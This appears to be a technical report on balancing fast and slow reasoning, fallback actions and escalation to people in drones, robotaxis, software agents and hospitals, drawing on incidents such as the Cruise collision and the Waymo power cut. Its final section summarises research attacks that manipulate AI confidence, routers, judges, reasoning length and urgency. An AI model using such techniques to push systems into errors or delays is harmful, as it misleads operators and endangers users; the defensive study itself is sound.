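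A single backup may not suit every problem. A delivery drone that can't land at its destination might be able to land in a field or a car park, but working out which is safer could take several seconds. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called AESOP that keeps such options available while a language model decides.

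1. During normal flight, the planner calculates a route to the destination and recovery routes to one or more safe places. It chooses a next move from which the recovery routes are still possible.
2. A small, fast model compares the current scene with scenes from earlier uneventful operation. It flags an anomaly if the scene is too different from all of them.
3. A language model then considers whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which recovery route to take. Meanwhile, the drone follows a path that is the first part of every recovery route still under consideration. The planner makes this shared part long enough to cover the language model's longest expected response time.
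4. When the answer arrives, the drone either resumes its normal route or follows the chosen recovery route.

The drone usually slows down on the shared path, which gives the language model more time. Slowing down early would also help the braking car. If the car slowed gently at 1 m/s² as soon as it was uncertain, it would have about 5 seconds for slower reasoning before it had to brake at 4 m/s², compared with 3.2 seconds if it kept its speed. If the object turned out to be harmless, the car would only have slowed from 72 to 54 km/h.

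Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen safe place within a fixed time of detecting the anomaly. The proof assumes that at least one recovery route exists at the start, that the drone moves as the model predicts, and that the language model answers within its time limit. It guarantees that the drone always has at least one recovery route, but not that it always has several. In their tests, several simple options designed by hand remained available.

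#### Tests on simulated and real drones

The researchers simulated 500 flights in which the drone had to reach the safe place chosen by the language model. They allowed 1.5 seconds for the model's answer.

| Planner | Reached the chosen place |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after detecting danger | 15% |
| Keeps recovery routes available but ignores the language model's delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

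The second planner's recovery routes were possible when the language model started reasoning, but most were no longer possible by the time the answer arrived.

The 100% result measures whether the drone reached the place the language model chose, not whether the choice was right. In a separate text-based test on aircraft anomalies, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous ones when it reasoned step by step and 65% when it answered at once. It also called for a recovery in 10% of the harmless cases with reasoning and 6% without. Even with reasoning, an aircraft relying on GPT-4 would have carried on normally in 11% of the dangerous cases.

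The researchers also demonstrated AESOP on a real drone that had to land on a red box. The drone could land on a blue box or hover in a holding area if another drone was already on the red one. In one test, a keyboard on the ground triggered the anomaly detector, and the language model correctly decided that the drone could land as planned.

On the real hardware, reasoning time depended heavily on the choice of language model. The fast model took about 0.03 seconds per scene, and finding and labelling the objects took about another 0.03. GPT-3.5 took an average of 3.1 seconds to reason about an anomaly, and GPT-4 took 18.9. Both are more than twice the 1.5 seconds used in the simulation, a figure taken from another study of GPT-4. The simulated drone planned only 4 seconds ahead, so with a model that took 19 seconds it would have needed a much longer plan or a place to hover.

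The time limit also has to be long enough for the slowest answers, and Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the drone should do if no answer arrives in time. A simple solution would be to choose a default recovery in advance, such as landing at the nearest site, and have a timer start it at the end of the shared path.

### When a fallback causes harm: the Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco while carrying out a fallback action. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published the report (Cruise, 2024), which includes a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

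A human-driven Nissan hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The times below start when the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands about 6.5 metres in front of the Cruise car |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a brief stop with her underneath |
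| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the car either pulled over out of traffic or stayed where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software wrongly identified a frontal collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Exponent also found that the car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but a map error made the software treat the location as unacceptable.

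Pulling over therefore did not meet the requirement that a fallback action need little information. To pull over safely, the car had to identify what it had hit, where the person was and where the road ended, and it got all three wrong. A side camera showed the person's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. The car eventually stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, without detecting that somebody was trapped.

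In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) criticises the idea behind the manoeuvre. The industry uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the stopped state that an automated car tries to reach after a failure. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be minimal. He argues that the car should have waited for remote assistance staff before moving. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already dragging the pedestrian by then.

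Waiting would also have kept more options open, because the car could still have pulled over a minute later, while an injury caused by moving can't be undone. Exponent similarly concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in this situation, and recalled 950 units of the driving system.

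Whether the car could have avoided the first impact is less clear. According to Exponent, braking would have prevented it only if the car had started at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, which was when the pedestrian landed in its lane. By then there was no time for reasoning, and Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either. Koopman emphasises the earlier warning signs. The car had tracked the pedestrian as she stopped in front of moving traffic in the next lane, and its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. Slowing down then would have given it more time to respond, which is also why AESOP's drone slows down before it understands an anomaly.

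The fault would have been hard to find by driving. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10–100 million miles, and its cars had driven a little over 5 million. Designers need simulations and tests with deliberately introduced faults to cover such rare cases, including some where the system wrongly identifies what just happened.

Staying put isn't always safe either. A car that stops on a railway crossing has to move, and one that stops in a narrow street may block an ambulance. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured pulling over because of public criticism after its cars had become stranded and blocked traffic. A better rule than always pulling over or always staying still would be to stay still after any collision until the car or a remote operator has established where nearby people are, except where stopping is known to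 be dangerous.

### Fallbacks for software agents

A language-model agent that manages files, payments or servers can't brake, but it can often limit what it changes.

| Fallback | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A reversible step | Archive customer records instead of deleting them | Other programs act on the change before anyone can undo it |
| Read-only mode | Keep reading server logs but change nothing | The fault is spreading and needs immediate action |
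| Waiting | Hold a payment to an unfamiliar account | The payment is for something urgent, such as medicine |

A step is reversible only if its consequences can be undone. An agent can restore a disabled user account in seconds, but if a doctor needed that account to look up a patient's allergies, the restoration might come too late. An agent can't take back an email once somebody has read it, but it can save the email as a draft instead of sending it.

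Waiting does harm whenever the situation is getting worse by itself. If malicious software is encrypting 100 files a minute, it could encrypt another 1,000 during ten minutes of careful diagnosis. Disconnecting the computer from the network would stop the software from spreading to other machines and would be easy to reverse. But if the computer controls a hospital ventilator, disconnecting it might endanger a patient. The acceptable fallback depends on what the machine does, so its owner should record that fallback before an emergency.

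Stopping halfway through a task can also be worse than either finishing or never starting. If an agent has taken money out of one account but hasn't yet paid it into another, switching to read-only mode leaves the money missing from both. Databases solve this problem with transactions, which either complete every step or undo them all. Similarly, an agent can check before each risky step that it will still be able to undo the work so far.

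An infusion pump that stops when it detects a doubtful dose may prevent an overdose, but a patient who needs the drug to maintain their blood pressure could collapse. Continuing at the last rate a clinician approved may be safer for that drug, while stopping may be safer for an opioid. The pump therefore needs a separate fallback for each type of drug, chosen before treatment starts.

### The cost of excessive caution

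A fallback used too often can do more harm than the danger it guards against. Suppose a car is unsure about 1,000 objects, one of which is a real hazard. Hitting that object would cause a loss of 500, and each hard stop causes an average loss of 1 through delay and the risk of a rear-end collision. Stopping hard for all 1,000 would cause a total loss of 1,000, twice as much as ignoring them all. If the car instead slowed gently for each object, losing 0.1 each time, and this gave it enough time to identify the real hazard and stop for it, the total loss would be 101.

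Cruise's cars provide some evidence about needless braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated reports that they braked too hard or became stuck in the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 7,632 hard-braking events and 10 reported crashes to which Cruise vehicles contributed. Four of the crashes injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. NHTSA found no crashes or injuries resulting from the cases it reviewed of cars becoming stuck, but it found that the risk depended heavily on the car's location.

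These figures can't show how often needless braking causes a crash, because the 7,632 events include appropriate braking, some of which probably prevented collisions. But the investigation did find that Cruise's cars could brake unexpectedly, for example after wrongly predicting the path of someone following closely behind, and Cruise issued a recall for this in August 2024. NHTSA closed the investigation after software updates reduced hard-braking incidents.

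Frequent checks can also turn a small error rate into frequent false alarms. In their text-based tests, Sinha and colleagues set the anomaly detector's threshold so that it would flag about 5% of ordinary scenes as unusual. At that rate, a drone that checked ten scenes a second would have a false alarm every two seconds on average. In practice, the alarms would come in clusters because consecutive scenes are similar, but the drone could still spend much of its flight slowing down unnecessarily. Designers should therefore measure false alarms per flight or per hour as well as per check. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the system could learn from the language model's assessments, so that the same harmless object doesn't trigger slow reasoning twice.

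False alarms do further harm if they lead people to ignore alarms in general. Suppose a hospital system checks 10,000 drug orders a day, of which 10 are dangerous. The first row of the table shows a sensitive alarm that detects 95% of the dangerous orders but also flags 5% of the safe ones, and the second shows a stricter alarm that detects fewer dangerous orders but rarely flags safe ones. The shares of alarms that staff act on are assumptions.

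| Alarm | Dangerous orders flagged | Safe orders flagged | Alarms staff act on | Dangerous orders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9.5 | About 500 | 50% | 4.75 |
| Strict | 8 | About 50 | 90% | 7.2 |

About 98% of the sensitive alarm's alerts are false, so staff have good reason to doubt each one. The strict alarm detects fewer dangerous orders but stops more of them in practice. A hospital could compare the alarms by recording what staff do after each alert, because detection rates alone would wrongly suggest that the sensitive alarm works better.

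## Passing the decision to a person

A pharmacist who reviews doubtful drug orders serves the same purpose as slower reasoning. The earlier rule, (*q* − *p*)*L* > *c*, still applies, with *q* now the probability that the person gets the case right. The main difference is capacity, because a hospital can rent more computing power within minutes but can't train another pharmacist the same day.

The time a person needs also has more parts than a model's running time:

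*T*ᵣ = time in the queue + time to understand the case + time to decide + transmission delay.

Transmission is usually the shortest part of the delay. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has staff who answer questions from its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. A question and its answer would use 0.3–0.5 of the 3.2 seconds the braking car had. The person would have to look at the scene, understand it and reply in the time left. Even with no queue, that is too little time to rely on.

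### Screening cases for an expert

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, tested two ways of sharing work between language models and a human expert. In the first, called "Ask", a reasoning model attempts every question and passes on those where its reasoning ran longest. To pass on 10% of questions, designers set the limit at the length that 90% of its outputs stay under. The second, "Fail Fast, or Ask", puts a quicker model in front. This model answers the question, estimates the probability that its answer is right, and compares the estimate with two thresholds:

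1. Above the upper threshold, the system gives the quick answer.
2. Between the two, the reasoning model tries the question, and can still pass it to the expert.
3. Below the lower threshold, the question goes straight to the expert.

The third route, the "fail fast" part, saves the minute or two that the reasoning model would have spent on a question it was likely to get wrong.

The test used 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. These are the results for each model working alone.

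| Model | Role | Errors | Average time | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Quick | 30.6% | 12.4 s | $0.004 |
| Qwen3 235B | Reasoning | 2.8% | 125.9 s | $0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 5.8% | 89.7 s | $0.079 |
| OpenAI o3 | Reasoning | 3.8% | 67.6 s | $0.019 |

Under "Ask", passing the 7.5% of questions with the longest outputs to an expert cut Qwen3's error rate on the rest from 2.8% to about 1% or less. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 5.8% to about 3% when the expert took 20% of questions, with most of the improvement coming from the first 7.5%. Passing on the longest outputs didn't help for o3. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's tuning of the model's thinking weakened the link between length and difficulty. Anyone planning to use length as a confidence signal therefore has to test it on their own model and retest it after an update.

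Using length as the signal also delays the handover, because the questions that reach the expert have first gone through the longest reasoning. A system could reduce the delay by handing the question over as soon as the output exceeds the limit, instead of waiting for an answer it will discard.

The next table shows the results when the quick model screened questions for DeepSeek R1. Accuracy covers only the questions the models answered themselves, and is averaged over settings in which the expert took between 0% and 20% of all questions.

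| Questions that skipped R1 | Average accuracy | Time saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | – | – |
| 50% | 93% | 26.2% | 35.7% |
| 60% | 91% | 36.5% | 45.8% |
| 75% | 85% | 54.8% | 64.1% |

The paper's abstract rounds the savings in the 60% row up to about 40% and 50%, and describes accuracy as staying above 90%. But the average error rate in that row more than doubles, from 4% to 9%, which might be fine for a homework service but not for drug orders. The combination did have a lower error rate than R1 alone when half the questions skipped R1 and the expert handled 15–20% of the total, but that is a lot of work for the expert.

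The time saved was also smaller than expected from the models' average times. If 60% of questions skip R1, the average time should be 12.4 + 0.4 × 89.7 = 48 seconds, a saving of 46%. The measured saving was 36.5%, which implies an average of about 57 seconds. Zellinger and Thomson call the difference *latency drag*. The quick model answers the easy questions itself, so R1 gets harder questions than average and takes longer over them. To bring the average to 57 seconds, R1 must have spent about 111 seconds on each, compared with its usual 90. Designers who rely on a slow reasoner's average time over all cases will therefore underestimate the delay for the cases passed to it.

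People probably show the same effect, but the study can't measure it because it assumes an expert who answers instantly and never makes a mistake. If the expert instead took 10% of questions and spent five minutes on each, the average time per question would rise by 30 seconds in both arrangements, and the saving from screening would fall from 36.5% to about 27%, not counting any time spent waiting for the expert.

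Zellinger and Thomson point out that if the same questions are hard for the model and the expert, the expert will make mistakes more often on the questions passed to them than they do overall. They call this "accuracy drag". A radiologist who is right about 95% of all scans might be right about only 70% of those that a good classifier flags as uncertain, in which case *q* in the escalation rule is 0.70. Zellinger and Thomson suggest using a test of only difficult questions to choose experts, since someone who gets bored and careless on routine questions may still be the best person for hard ones.

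### Handing a car back to its driver

In an automated car, the person who takes over may be the driver. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows automated lane-keeping systems to drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. It sets out when such a system must prompt the driver to take over and what the car does if the driver doesn't respond.

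| Situation | Action | Time or limit |
|---|---|---|
| An event known in advance, such as the motorway exit | Ask the driver to take over | Early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond |
| An unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings | Ask the driver to take over | As soon as the system detects it |
| The driver has not yet responded | Keep driving, perhaps more slowly, and strengthen the warning | Within 4 s of the request |
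| The driver still doesn't respond | Minimum-risk manoeuvre: slow to a stop with the hazard lights on | No sooner than 10 s after the request; normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
| A severe failure of the car or system | Minimum-risk manoeuvre | May start at once |
| An imminent collision | Emergency manoeuvre: brake as hard as necessary, swerve, or both | When braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid the collision |

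The 10 seconds and the braking limit determine how early the system must prompt the driver. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs about 160 more to stop at 4 m/s². The system must therefore prompt the driver at least 520 metres before a known exit, or 19 seconds before the car would come to a halt. At 60 km/h, 200 metres is enough.

The braking car from earlier was travelling at 72 km/h, 120 metres from a stationary object. At that speed it would reach the object in 6 seconds, less than the 10 seconds the driver gets to take over. The regulation therefore requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane by itself. Braking at 1.7 m/s² would be enough from 120 metres, so this isn't yet an emergency as the regulation defines it. If the car first detected the object at 40 metres, it would need to brake at 5 m/s² or more, and the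 emergency manoeuvre would apply.

The system must also check that the driver, its slow reasoner, is available before it needs them. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if they don't respond within 15 seconds, it prompts them to take over. At that point it must switch off any film or game on the car's own screens. After the driver takes hold of the wheel, the system must also confirm that they are attentive before it ends the procedure, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road.

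The sequence works because the car has something it can do whether the driver is asleep or alert. The rule sets ten seconds as the minimum wait before the manoeuvre starts, but that doesn't mean every driver can understand an unfamiliar situation in that time. Taking over after nine seconds with a poor grasp of the traffic may be less safe than letting the car carry out the manoeuvre. The discussion of the Cruise collision above covers what makes such a manoeuvre safe.

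These times come from the version of the regulation that entered into force in January 2023, and later amendments have changed other parts of it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises a supplement on lane changes and terminology, adopted by the UN's vehicle forum, and mentions no change to the handover times. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under a separate UN regulation for automated driving systems. Manufacturers of those systems would have to follow that regulation instead, so designers should check which one applies before using the 10-second figure.

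### Why a small increase in requests can cause a long wait

A driver only has one car to attend to, while a remote operator may serve dozens. Suppose a team can answer 10 requests a minute, and write μ for that rate and λ for the number that arrive each minute. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and the time to answer each one varies, the average time from sending a request to getting an answer is

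1/(μ − λ) minutes.

| Requests a minute | Share of time the team is busy | Average time to an answer | Requests that take over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 min | 1% |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 min | 14% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 min | 37% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 min | 61% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 min | 90% |

Going from 8 to 9.5 requests a minute is a 19% increase, but it quadruples the average time. At 12 a minute, there is no stable average, because the backlog grows by two requests a minute. After half an hour, 60 requests are waiting, and a new one takes about six minutes to reach the front.

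This means the cost of escalation, *c*, rises with the request rate. At 8 requests a minute, one more request adds about 2.5 minutes of waiting, half a minute for the machine that sent it and two minutes shared among the others. At 9.5 a minute, it adds about 40 minutes, 38 of which fall on the others. If each machine compares only its own expected wait with its own expected gain, they will all escalate too often. It is better to raise *c* for every machine as the queue grows, so that only the cases that would gain most from a person's decision are escalated. The rest can use slow reasoning or a fallback.

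The model also assumes that requests are independent, but systems often lose confidence at the same time. A team that can handle 10 requests a minute can keep up with 100 delivery robots that each ask for help about five times an hour, or about 8.3 requests a minute in total. If fog covers the whole city and each robot asks three times as often, 25 requests arrive every minute. After ten minutes, 150 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 15 minutes. The operator could not have predicted this from an ordinary week's records, because the robots' requests are unrelated on ordinary days.

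### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog led to delays that contributed to congestion.

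Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that some traffic lights had gone out by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests from the cars rose well above the usual level and replies slowed. The cars are built to wait for a person to reply, so some of them stayed stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

Confirmation requests therefore contributed to the stopped cars, by Waymo's account, but it is harder to say how many cars they stopped. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. The total includes stops caused by other drivers and ordinary congestion, and Waymo argues that a car may not have needed help each time. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by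 itself.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That can't be right if only 829 were in the area, so the figure probably counts stops rather than cars. It also reports that staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which fits Waymo's percentage. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

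Lost phone coverage may have made things worse. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention the network. The two explanations call for different remedies, since more staff wouldn't help a car that can't reach them.

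The staffing leaves little room for a surge in requests. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds, the 70 assistants could answer 140 a minute. The 829 cars in the affected area alone would exceed that if each made a request every five minutes. The 30 seconds and the five minutes are guesses, and outsiders don't have real figures for any of the big fleets. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered questions from Senator Ed Markey about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff intervene.

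Waymo's fix was mostly to have its cars request help less often. The company can now mark a region as having a power cut, so the cars can account for dark traffic lights, and a sudden rise in requests about traffic signals triggers an internal alert. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo director said that cars at dark lights in such an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

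This seems right when hundreds of cars send the same query at once. One person can answer it for the whole fleet, whereas answering each car separately would occupy the whole team. But the shared answer can be wrong for every car. If somebody marks the wrong district, or police are directing traffic at one of the junctions, a car that no longer sends queries has only its own fast judgement to rely on.

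The power cut also shows that waiting for a person is itself an action that needs the same scrutiny as any other fallback. A single car standing still for 20 seconds at a quiet junction does little harm, but when dozens of cars stop on streets that ambulances need, the harm grows with every minute. A request should therefore have a deadline. If no answer has arrived by then, the car could pull over where there is room, which would at least clear the junction.

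### When the person gives the wrong answer

A quick reply from a person can be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

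Waymo says its cars can reject a remote assistant's advice, and every company that replied to Senator Markey made a similar claim about dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case, in which the car had already taken the right action before it requested advice, casts doubt on that claim.

A system can do better by treating the reply as evidence. Suppose the car puts the probability of a school bus with active signals at 90%, and remote assistants give the wrong answer to this kind of question 5% of the time. After a "No", the probability is

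(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.32.

A one-in-three chance that children are crossing is far too high for the car to drive on. A second assistant who independently says "No" would lower it to about 2%, which may still be too high. Only a "No" needs a second opinion, because it lets the car go and, if wrong, could kill a child, while a "Yes" keeps the car stopped. In a power cut, these second opinions would lengthen the queue, so an operator can use them for only a few kinds of question.

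### Whether more time helps the person

The queue matters less if a hurried person decides as well as an unhurried one. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested 204 junior doctors in Canada on 20 computer-based cases. They told one group to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the other to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group averaged 69 seconds per case and got 44.5% right, while the careful group averaged 89 seconds and got 45.0% right, a difference in accuracy that could easily be chance.

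The study compared doctors from different years instead of assigning them to groups at random, so its evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. The extra time was also only twenty seconds, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from an hour with the reference books or from another blood test. Doctors in both groups spent 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong, probably because those cases were harder. Going over the same facts again doesn't help a doctor who has never learned to recognise the disease.

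Real time pressure made doctors' diagnoses much less accurate in one small study. ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016), in *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?*, randomly assigned 42 senior residents in internal medicine to diagnose written cases with or without time pressure. The average accuracy score was 0.33 with time pressure and 0.51 without it, which amounts to 37% more errors under pressure.

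The two results are compatible. Even the quick group of doctors in Canada could take as long as they felt they needed, and being told to reflect added almost nothing. Those under pressure may have had to stop before they were ready, or the pressure itself may have distracted them. This suggests that when a system hands cases to people, reviewers should have enough time to finish, and that reminding them to think carefully is unlikely to help much. If they are still unsure, a specialist or a new test is likely to help more than a little extra time.

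Reviewers often see the machine's answer along with the case, which can change how time pressure affects their decisions. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave tested how people use AI advice to solve reasoning problems under time pressure. Accurate advice offset the effect of the time pressure, and faulty advice lowered accuracy.

The cases escalated to a person are the ones where the fast answer is most likely to be wrong. But a pharmacist with forty orders waiting and a suggested dose on the screen may simply approve it, and the review would then add little. Hiding the suggestion until the pharmacist has entered a dose would keep the two judgements separate but slow the review. A hospital could test whether this is necessary by adding a few orders with known mistakes to the queue on a busy afternoon and counting how many the pharmacists catch, with supervision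 to ensure that none reaches a patient.

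## Manipulating confidence, time and fallbacks

Someone can also fill a review queue deliberately. Anyone who can influence a system's inputs, such as a customer writing a request or a stranger leaving an object beside a road, may be able to change whether the system responds quickly, reasons more slowly or uses its fallback. They only need to change its confidence, its estimate of the time available or the signs that trigger its fallback, and don't have to control its answer.

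| What the attacker does | How the system responds | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Raises confidence in a wrong answer | Acts without slow reasoning | The error goes through unchecked |
| Lowers confidence in right answers | Escalates nearly everything | Better answers at the operator's expense, or long waits for everyone else |
| Prolongs the reasoning | Misses its deadline | A decision made without the reasoning |
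| Invents a deadline | Skips slow reasoning | Less scrutiny of a request |
| Imitates a hazard | Starts the fallback | A stopped car or a blocked payment |

Early versions of these attacks targeted image classifiers. *A Panda?* (2020) studied early-exit networks, which stop computing after a few layers if their confidence is already high. Its attack removed 90–100% of the benefit of stopping early, and made responses 1.5–5 times slower when a device and a remote server shared the work. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) described an attack that distorted a classifier's confidence without changing its answers, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have detected it.

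### Raised confidence

In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked a system that classifies headlines about gold prices. A small language model answers first, a separate judge accepts or rejects the answer, and a larger model handles the rejected cases. They added text to the headlines that pushed the judge to accept wrong answers and reject correct ones.

| Text added to the headline | Accuracy | Escalated | Time per headline |
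|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 55% | 4.8 s |
| Random text | 69.5% | 69% | 5.4 s |
| Attack on the judge | 46.5% | 45% | 4.2 s |
| Attack on the judge and the small model | 23.0% | 21% | 2.5 s |

The attack on the judge lowered accuracy by 31.5 percentage points but escalations by only 10, because the judge was escalating the wrong cases. An operator who watched only speed would have thought the system had improved slightly. Random text alone lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, so not all of the drop came from deceiving the judge.

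The attackers had full access to the models for these results, but the text for the combined attack also worked on commercial models it wasn't designed for. A system that paired Grok-3-mini with Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 94.0% to 74.5%, while Claude alone fell only from 94.0% to 88.0%. Most of the drop therefore came from letting a weaker model and a judge decide which cases Claude would see.

Routers that judge the request before any model answers have a similar weakness. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used an attack to keep difficult mathematics questions on a weak model, which cut one router's score from 38.0 to 15.1 out of 100. The same type of attack had almost no effect on another router, and on other question sets it sent more of that router's questions to the strong model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strange text makes a request look more complex, which would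 also explain why random text increased escalations in the headline test. Suppressing escalation may therefore be harder than forcing it. It is also more dangerous in a high-risk system, because attackers can cause missed escalations on top of the confident errors that occur anyway.

### Lowered confidence

In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered images to lower a small model's confidence in its answers about them. On one question set, the average probability the model gave its chosen answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04. The system then escalated nearly every question, even with a threshold meant to escalate only a small share. Alterations designed for one question set also worked on two others.

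The attack improved the answers because they now came from a stronger model. In one system set to escalate 10% of questions, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 89.7%. The operator pays for the stronger model, and other users may have to wait. If the operator had planned capacity for slow answers in 10% of cases, it would have to grow about tenfold to handle all of them. Otherwise, nearly all slow answers could arrive late, as they did in the earlier server-load test.

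Switching to a different confidence signal from the same model wouldn't have solved the problem. Agreement between repeated samples fell from 0.55 to 0.30 on the same questions, and a measure based on the whole response fell from 0.86 to 0.49. The attackers didn't need to know which signal the system used, but they needed access to the small model or a closely related one.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked routers, making them send the strong model up to 99% of the mathematics questions that would normally have gone to the weak one. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that such attacks work on commercial routers without reducing the quality of the responses.

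### Prolonged reasoning

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and Naseh (2025) tampered with material that reasoning models read while answering questions. The models wrote 13, 46 and 12 times as many reasoning tokens on three question sets and still gave correct answers. The attack would therefore be detectable from response times but not from the answers.

*ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports that its attack produced an average of 18,759 tokens per response across ten models. A survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), puts this at 6–7 times the normal length. At 64 tokens per second, a response would take about 5 minutes instead of 45 seconds. A laboratory with a two-minute deadline would normally get its answer in time, but not under attack.

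The survey warns that how many times longer an attack makes a model's output often depends on the operator's settings. If a model normally writes 1,000 tokens and an attack makes it write to its limit, the increase is tenfold with a limit of 10,000 tokens and thirtyfold with a limit of 30,000.

Driving leaves much less room for delay. *ReasonBreak* (2026) found that response time rose linearly with the number of reasoning tokens in driving models. *VidDoS* (2026) examines a driving system that can't start a new decision until it finishes the last one, so one long response also delays the decisions after it.

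*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured the effect of such delays without an attacker. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the driving model completed 92–100% of its routes. With 200 milliseconds, it completed at most about 8%, and collision rates reached 83–100%. The model controlled the car directly, which is a strong reason never to let slow reasoning block the fast controller. An outside timer stops an attacker from delaying the decision past the deadline, but the attacker can still make the system decide without its slow reasoning.

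### False urgency

In tests, claims of urgency have had only a small effect on how long models reason. When Wang and colleagues added urgent wording to questions, Llama-70B used 6.5–10.4% fewer tokens and its accuracy barely changed.

The effect on agents' choices can be larger. In the job negotiations described earlier, Sehgal and colleagues found that repeatedly reminding agents to hurry, without saying how much time was left, led to more deals than an accurate countdown did. The difference was clear with a six-minute limit. A vague claim of urgency can influence an agent more than accurate information about time. Zhang and colleagues also mention a news report that a request for speed made GPT-5's router choose a faster, less secure model.

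The rule for judging urgency may be easier to exploit than the model is. In an earlier example, a 2% chance of urgency was enough to justify a quick response. An attacker who can make an emergency seem 3% likely can prevent the system from reasoning at all. The experiments on urgent wording don't measure how often this would work on a high-risk system.

### Fallbacks triggered on purpose

An attacker can use a cautious rule to stop the system. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. Two bicycles parked beside the road left the car stuck at an empty four-way junction. The software checked too wide an area for waiting traffic, so it treated the bicycles as road users with priority. This single scenario, in an older version of the software, shows that the failure was possible but not how common it would be.

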